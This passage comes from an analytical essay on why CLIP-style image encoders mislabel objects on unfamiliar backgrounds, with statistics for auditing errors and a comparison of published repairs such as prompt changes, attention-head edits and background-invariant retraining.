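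The average also hides the interaction between background and object size. In the table above, an unfamiliar background lowers accuracy by 35 points when the object is small and 10 when it is not. The 22.5-point figure is the average for a collection in which half the objects are small. A second model could score 80%, 57.5%, 47.5% and 25% in the same four conditions (familiar background, unfamiliar background, small object, and small object on an unfamiliar background) and have the same Shapley values with no interaction. Someone who labels close-up photographs would lose 10 points to unfamiliar backgrounds with the first model and 22.5 with the second. The full table should therefore appear next to the averages.

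### How many errors to examine

When an investigator finds a share *p* in a random sample of *n* errors, the 95% uncertainty is roughly

± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a cause accounts for 15% of 200 errors, the uncertainty is about 5 points either way, so the true share could plausibly be between 10% and 20%. Halving that uncertainty takes about 800 errors. For two models with 200 errors each, the uncertainty in the difference between their shares is about 7 points, so shares of 15% and 20% don't show that the models differ. Comparing models with different error rates also requires converting each share of errors into a share of all images.

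As with COVAR's edited images, the real uncertainty is larger if many of the errors come from one class or from versions of a few photographs. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) had the same problem because it reused microscope slides across conditions. It used its first analysis only to rank the factors, and required the effects to reappear in a full-scale run and on new models and data. An image audit could similarly set its thresholds and repair rules on half of the errors and report results on the other half.

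### Testing the correct labels too

A sample of errors can't show how often the background helps. Suppose a model labels 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and replacing the backgrounds with neutral ones corrects 45 of the 300 errors but makes 70 of the 700 correct labels wrong. An audit of the errors alone would find that the background matters in 4.5% of the photographs, when the real figure is at least 11.5%. The neutral backgrounds would lower accuracy from 70% to 67.5%.

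Meivar and Avidan found a much larger imbalance with SigLIP 2, where greying out the surroundings made about 30 searches fail for every one it fixed. The grey fill probably caused some of these failures, but the result is a reason not to treat every background as a nuisance.

Proposed repairs need the same check. *How Far Is Too Far?* tested a rule that sometimes replaced the classifier's best guess with its second-best, depending on where in the image the evidence for each was. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors but made 456 correct labels wrong. The researchers chose its settings using the same images, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

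The investigator should therefore apply the same background swaps, size changes and placebo edits to a random sample of images that CLIP labeled correctly, and record how many labels become wrong and how much the margins fall.

### The four failures side by side

| Failure | Sign in accuracy | Sign in attribution | Deciding intervention | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Falls when only the background changes | Heat on the scenery, or on the object if the wrong label is plausible | Swap to neutral scenes, with a placebo edit | Taking any drop on unusual backgrounds as proof of background reliance |
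| Viewpoint | Falls at unusual angles, even on a plain background | Heat on the object, often with a label unlike the true class | Show the same object from a usual angle | Blaming the model for faults in a generated view |
| Scale | Falls for nearly every class as the object shrinks | Heat moves to the background | Enlarge the object, and separately blank the background | Taking the moving heat for a preference, when the object has lost its detail |
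| Fine-grained confusion | Recovers when similar classes count as one | Heat on the object, with a label that resembles the true class | Remove the similar names | Assuming that the background played no part because the two classes look alike |

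## Where background reliance comes from and what reduces it

Training on captions can turn a background into a cue for an object even when no caption mentions the background. When a photograph of a polar bear on snow is captioned "polar bear", the image embedding carries information about both the bear and the snow, so training moves the caption's embedding towards both. After many such pairs, an empty snowfield may match "polar bear" better than it matches "camel".

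Snow is also an efficient cue. If, for example, 100 of the 32,768 captions in a training batch belong to snowy pictures, detecting snow rules out more than 99% of the wrong captions before the encoder has learned anything about bears. The encoder needs features of the animal only to tell the correct caption from the others that remain, such as "Arctic fox" and "ski slope". Zoo photographs of polar bears weaken the cue, but there may be few of them.

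### A theorem with one object and one background

Wang and colleagues turned this account into a theorem by reducing each picture to two numbers, one for the object and one for the background. The two classes are coded +1 and −1. The object number varies around the class code with variance σ². The background number varies with variance *s*² around either +μ or −μ, and the sign of that center matches the class code with probability *p*. The caption depends on the same two numbers. Both encoders are linear, meaning they only multiply their input by a matrix, and the training loss is a simplified version of CLIP's.

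The theorem assumes that the background almost always agrees with the class (*p* close to 1) and that the background number varies less around its centre than the object number does. It also assumes a strong background, with μ at least (σ² + 2)/2, a large training set, and inputs with enough dimensions for a training set of that size.

The result is easier to read with three abbreviations. *A* = 1 + σ² is the weight that the trained model gives the object, *B* = 2μ*p* − 1 is the weight it gives the background, and *D* = √(*A*²σ² + *B*²*s*²) measures the noise. Apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows,

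error rate when the background disagrees with the class ≥ Φ((*B* − *A*)/*D*)

accuracy when the background agrees with the class ≥ Φ((*A* + *B*)/*D*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With σ = 1, *s* = 0.5, μ = 2 and *p* almost 1, the object's weight is 2, the background's weight is 3 and *D* is 2.5. The model labels at least 98% of pictures correctly when the background matches the object and mislabels at least 66% when it doesn't, compared with 50% for random guessing between two classes.

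The theorem depends heavily on its condition on μ. If μ is 1.5, the smallest value the condition allows here, the two weights are equal and the guaranteed error rate is exactly 50%. So the theorem proves that matching captions can teach a model to rely on the background when the background is a strong and almost perfect cue. It doesn't show how many classes in web data have such a background.

The theorem's simplifications also limit how well it applies to CLIP. It assumes that every caption includes the background number, but many real captions leave the background out. The simplified loss counts all wrong captions equally, while CLIP's loss gives most weight to wrong captions that score nearly as high as the right one. A polar bear on grass that matches "cow" too well would therefore have a larger effect on the real model than on the linear one. The theorem also doesn't cover models trained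 on class labels, so it can't explain why ImageNet models did better on CounterAnimal.

For that comparison, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, which shows objects from nine classes on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of each class's pictures have the background colour assigned to that class, and the rest have one of ten other colours. In the test pictures, each object appears on a colour assigned to one of the other eight classes. They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, with CLIP's own training objective. One version used captions that named only the object, and another used captions that also named the background colour. As a baseline, they attached a new classifier to the same image encoders and trained it on ordinary labels.

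Neither kind of caption made the models noticeably more robust than ordinary labels did. Wang and colleagues tested whether CLIP's text encoder was too weak to use the extra words, but simulating a perfect text encoder gave similar results. This is fair evidence that CLIP's objective offers no protection against a strong background cue, even when the captions describe that cue. It isn't evidence that the objective is especially harmful, since training on ordinary labels did no better. The experiment also used only nine classes on plain-coloured backgrounds, so its results may not carry over to training on 400 million web photographs.

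### Are scene embeddings sums of their parts?

Zaazou and Thomas looked for the source of the problem in the trained model instead. They pasted random objects onto random backgrounds to make 300,000 scenes, and compared the embedding of each scene with the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. Their additivity score is the cosine similarity between the two:

score = cos(scene, object + background)

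Among ViT-B/16-sized models, the average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 for a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 0.66 for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions or labels. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that the background remains strongly encoded in CLIP-style embeddings as a separate component, which may explain errors caused by backgrounds.

However, a high score can arise without any additivity. The embeddings of natural images all point in roughly similar directions, as the paper itself notes. Suppose that any two embeddings have the same cosine similarity *c*, whatever the images show. The scene's dot product with the sum is then 2*c*, and the sum has length √(2 + 2*c*), so

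score = 2*c* / √(2 + 2*c*)

With *c* = 0.8, the score is already 0.84, higher than CLIP's. The last column of this table gives the value of *c* that would produce each published score without additivity.

| Image encoder (ViT-B/16) | Published score | Shared cosine that gives the same score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| CLIP | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Trained on ImageNet-1K | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| DINOv2 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

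The paper doesn't report the typical cosine between unrelated images for these encoders, so we can't tell how much of its scores comes from additivity and how much from this shared direction. The ranking is uncertain for the same reason, since SigLIP 2 may score higher than CLIP only because its image embeddings lie closer together.

A researcher could settle this by subtracting the average image embedding from every embedding before computing the score and, as a second control, by comparing each scene with the sum of a different object and a different background. If those mismatched sums scored 0.80 for CLIP, the published 0.82 would mean very little.

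For text, the paper does list the similarity between the parts. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the embeddings of two single-word prompts have an average cosine of 0.61, which would give a score of 0.68 by the formula above. The actual score for prompts containing both words is 0.90, so text embeddings behave much like sums. The difference is much smaller for the larger SigLIP 2 model, where the corresponding scores are 0.80 and 0.85.

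An experiment by Zaazou and Thomas supports the idea more directly for images. They pasted the same object onto up to 40 backgrounds and averaged the embeddings. With more backgrounds, the average became more similar to the object's name and less similar to the names of backgrounds. Averaging therefore removes much of what the individual backgrounds contribute, even if the embeddings aren't exact sums.

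### Repairs, and what their success proves

A repair can raise a model's accuracy on unusual backgrounds without reducing its reliance on backgrounds. It can correct the same label by shrinking the background's part of the margin, enlarging the object's part, or shifting the balance between two class names.

Masking the background acts most directly, but the mask can itself cause errors, as MaskAdaptedCLIP's low score on ImageNet-S suggests.

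An early alternative was to name the background in the prompt. An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, had CLIP estimate how likely each background was and then choose a class given that background. For a bird on water, the choice is between "a photo of a landbird, on water" and "a photo of a waterbird, on water". The final probability of a class averages over the possible backgrounds:

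P(class) = sum over backgrounds of P(class, given the background) × P

The results on Waterbirds were inconsistent. Adding two backgrounds, land and water, to the prompts raised worst-group accuracy from 47.3% to 66.1% for ViT-B/32 but lowered it from 26.8% to 16.1% for ViT-B/16. With more backgrounds, such as "in forest", accuracy fell to 60.3% for ViT-B/32 and rose to 41.1% for ViT-B/16.

The additivity of text embeddings may explain this. If each embedding were an exact sum of an object part and a background part, adding "on water" to both class names would change both scores by the same amount and leave the predicted label unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come from the embeddings not being exact sums or from rescaling them to length one, and both effects are hard to predict.

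An and colleagues also ran a control on ImageNet, with 13 changes to the images such as rotation, blur and added fog. Describing the change correctly in the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 1.16 points, compared with 0.64 points for a string of random characters and 0.57 for a wrong description. About half of the gain therefore did not depend on the content of the description.

### Editing the model's internal signals

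Yeo and colleagues edited individual attention heads. They took pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds and compared the ones CLIP got wrong with the ones it got right. They assumed that heads contributing relatively more in the wrong cases carried the background's influence, and replaced each of those heads' output with its average over the dataset. In the heads that distinguished the birds, they amplified features that GPT-4o had listed as visual differences between the classes.

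Averaging out the background heads and amplifying the bird features raised ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 49.7% to 73.3%. Doing the same to random heads worked poorly, so the choice of heads mattered. But amplifying the bird features alone helped substantially more than averaging out the background heads alone. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from strengthening the bird features, which leaves the background's influence in place.

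The repair raised accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard photographs only from 54.8% to 55.2% when Yeo and colleagues reused the background heads they had found on Waterbirds. Those heads may be specific to birds on land and water, and choosing among many classes is harder than choosing between two. A small gain would also be expected if backgrounds cause only a small part of CounterAnimal's gap, as the attribution results suggest. Three competing repairs lowered accuracy on the hard photographs.

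Another approach deletes background information from the finished embedding. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, broke the embeddings from a ViT-B/32 into 50 components, each of which they could match with text descriptions. Deleting the components that described backgrounds and rebuilding the embedding from the rest raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding from all 50 components gave only 39.0%, so the deletion caused almost all of the improvement.

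This control makes the result stronger evidence of background reliance than a rise in accuracy alone would be. The result still depends on which components the researchers counted as background, since a component for lakes might also carry information about ducks.

On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, the same method raised accuracy from 6.2% to 18.8%. But recall averaged over the classes stayed close to zero, so the model probably improved only on a few common classes.

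### Training the encoder to ignore backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas retrained the image encoder itself, with a method they call Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training. They pasted each of about 5,000 birds onto ten random backgrounds and averaged the ten embeddings to get a target, or anchor, for that bird. They then pasted the birds onto new backgrounds and trained the encoder to place each picture at its bird's anchor:

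loss = 1 − cos(embedding of the picture, anchor of the bird)

The best-known result, a worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds, comes from a linear classifier trained on labelled birds, not from zero-shot classification. The test is severe because every waterbird in the training data was on water and every landbird was on land. The classifier scored 91.8% with the retrained CLIP encoder and 24.5% with the original. With SigLIP 2, it scored 92.7% using the retrained encoder and 21.9% using the original.

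A control encoder trained with ordinary class labels on the same pictures of birds pasted onto random backgrounds reached 71.4% for CLIP and 76.8% for SigLIP 2. A large part of the improvement therefore comes from the random backgrounds, and the rest from the anchors.

The table compares the zero-shot results of the three methods that change the model or its embeddings with those of naming the background.

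| Repair | Model | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming two backgrounds (An and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 16.1% |
| Naming more backgrounds (An and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 41.1% |
| Correcting attention heads (Yeo and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 73.3% |
| Deleting background concepts (Zhao and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 38.1% | 60.7% |
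| Anchor pre-training (Zaazou and Thomas) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Anchor pre-training (Zaazou and Thomas) | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 50.9% | 59.1% |

The papers used different prompts and checkpoints, and the starting points for ViT-B/16 range from 26.8% to 51.3%, so the methods can't be ranked by their final figures.

The last two rows show that many of the remaining errors have another cause. After anchor pre-training, swapping the background hardly shifted the embeddings. The measured shift fell from 30.4 to 2.2 for CLIP and from 36.8 to 2.5 for SigLIP 2. Yet SigLIP 2 still mislabelled 41% of the worst group. A trained classifier gets over 90% of that group right with the same encoder, so the embeddings contain enough information to tell the birds apart. The likely cause is how the birds are matched to the names "waterbird" and "landbird", which anchor pre-training doesn't adjust.

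A damaged encoder can still score well on Waterbirds. In one experiment, Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two arbitrary directions, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. With a trained classifier, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%. But a classifier trained on the same encoder to tell bramblings from bulbuls in CounterAnimal's photographs had a worst-group accuracy of 11.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

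The proper anchors did better on real photographs. For SigLIP 2, zero-shot worst-group accuracy on bramblings and bulbuls rose from 36.3% to 56.7%. The method also helped with trucks, which were not among the vehicles used for retraining, so the encoder seems to have learned to ignore backgrounds behind vehicles in general.

### Larger models and better data

Most users can't retrain an encoder, but they can choose a different one. Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models and models trained on filtered data have smaller drops in accuracy on CounterAnimal, while more data of the same kind barely helps. For ViT-B/16, training on 2 billion LAION pairs instead of 400 million reduced the drop only from 20.94 to 20.00 points.

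The odds of a correct label are less encouraging. The accuracies and drops in the table below come from Wang and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

| CLIP model | Training data | Easy (%) | Drop (points) | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18 | 20.00 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23 | 15.96 | 2.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.74 | 12.61 | 2.2 |
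| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.81 | 13.49 | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57 | 10.61 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 80.36 | 16.12 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 85.03 | 14.42 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.29 | 9.39 | 2.1 |

From the smallest LAION-2B model to the largest, the drop in accuracy nearly halves, but the factor by which the odds of a correct label fall only shrinks from 2.4 to 2.1. Filtering the data has a similarly small effect on that factor for ViT-B/16. Most of the reduction in the drop therefore accompanies higher accuracy on both groups of photographs. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, so size and filtering may still give some extra protection. For someone who only wants fewer wrong labels, the largest model is clearly better, since it mislabels 23% of the hard photographs and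 the smallest mislabels 47%.

COVAR also provides little evidence that the training set changes the mix of errors. Agarwal and colleagues attributed 15.7% to 17.1% of errors to the background among the ViT-L/14 models with 224-pixel input, whichever dataset the model was trained on. These are shares of errors, so a better dataset could still have reduced the number of background-driven errors.

The evidence on patch size is mixed. On CounterAnimal, moving from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches reduces the drop from 23.51 to 16.52 points for OpenAI's models and from 22.22 to 16.12 for the DataComp ones. The odds factor also falls, from 2.7 to 2.1 for OpenAI's models and from 2.7 to 2.3 for DataComp's. But the model used to select CounterAnimal's photographs was a ViT-B/32, which also has 32-pixel patches, and this may exaggerate the difference.

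COVAR avoids this bias. In its results, the DataComp model with smaller patches had a much lower share of background-driven errors than its larger-patch counterpart when objects were reduced in scale. OpenAI's smaller-patch model showed no such drop on full-size objects with new backgrounds. Smaller patches may help mainly when the object is small enough to fit into a few of them.

Higher resolution modestly reduced the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost 15.10 points with 224-pixel images and 13.21 with 336-pixel images. The larger input covers both the animal and the background with more patches, so the improvement could come from a clearer view of the animal.

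### Matching the repair to the failure

Methods that reduce background reliance don't address the cause of viewpoint errors. If a mattress seen from the front looks like a laptop to CLIP, removing the bedroom from the image won't change the mattress's appearance, and may remove the best clue that it is a mattress. Training on images that show objects from more angles is a more plausible remedy.

Describing the image's orientation in the prompt takes much less effort but seems to help little. When An and colleagues turned ImageNet pictures upside down, accuracy was 51.17% with a plain prompt, 52.48% with a prompt that mentioned the correct orientation, and 52.19% with one that wrongly called the picture upright. The correct description therefore raised accuracy by only 0.29 points more than the wrong one.

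For small objects, the best fix depends on the results of the grey-background and zoom tests. If the object is still recognizable but the background causes the error, masking the background or using an encoder that ignores it could help. If the object covers too few patches, cropping around it or using a larger input is more promising. Changing the encoder cannot recover detail that is missing from the image file.

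There is also little evidence that anchor pre-training works for small objects. Zaazou and Thomas scaled the birds to 60–80% of the picture's width and height and centred them. An encoder trained only on such pictures may not learn to ignore a background that fills almost the whole frame.

Telling similar classes apart requires stronger evidence about the object. Yeo and colleagues took a step toward this by amplifying bird features drawn from a list of visible differences between two classes. The method is harder to apply to 1,000 classes, because each class has to be compared with a suitably similar one. Larger models don't clearly solve the problem either, since similar-class errors on COVAR were about as common with the stronger models as with the weaker ones.

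Removing the background can fix CLIP's label for the jaguar on grassland, but it would cause an error on a jaguar that CLIP recognizes only because of the forest.

### When the background was useful

This trade-off probably appears in Waterbirds too. Before anchor pre-training, CLIP correctly labelled about 85% of waterbirds on water. Afterwards, it correctly labelled 75% of all waterbirds and 72.1% of the worst group. If the worst group is still waterbirds on land, accuracy on water must be near 78%, about 7 points lower than before. This is a rough estimate because the figures may come from different training runs. Anchor pre-training raised accuracy by about 21 points for waterbirds on land, where the background had been misleading, but apparently lowered it for those on water, where the background had helped.

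The repair raises overall accuracy on waterbirds in a collection where half of them are on land. If only 10% were on land, it would lower accuracy by about 4.2 points (0.1 × 21 − 0.9 × 7 = −4.2). Worst-group accuracy doesn't show this difference because it doesn't account for how common each group is.

Anchor pre-training also destroyed much of CLIP's ability to recognize places. Zaazou and Thomas tested the retrained encoder on photographs of scenes without birds, and accuracy fell from 92% to 1% for canyons, from 81% to 1% for oceans and from 93% to 0% for classrooms. Accuracy fell less for scenes with a distinct central object, such as igloos, where it went from 93% to 81%. The retrained encoder can therefore replace CLIP for identifying birds but not for sorting a general photograph collection.

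A narrower edit may do less harm. Yeo and colleagues found that the head they corrected mainly encoded the association between bird and background, while another head encoded the background itself. Disabling this other head damaged background recognition much more than disabling the corrected one. This suggests that, at least in this dataset, a repair can weaken the link between water and "waterbird" while leaving the model able to recognize water.

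Zaazou and Thomas recommend their method for wildlife cameras, where a model should still recognize an animal after someone moves the camera to a new place. They advise against it for autonomous driving, where a red octagon is a stop sign only if it stands in a traffic scene.
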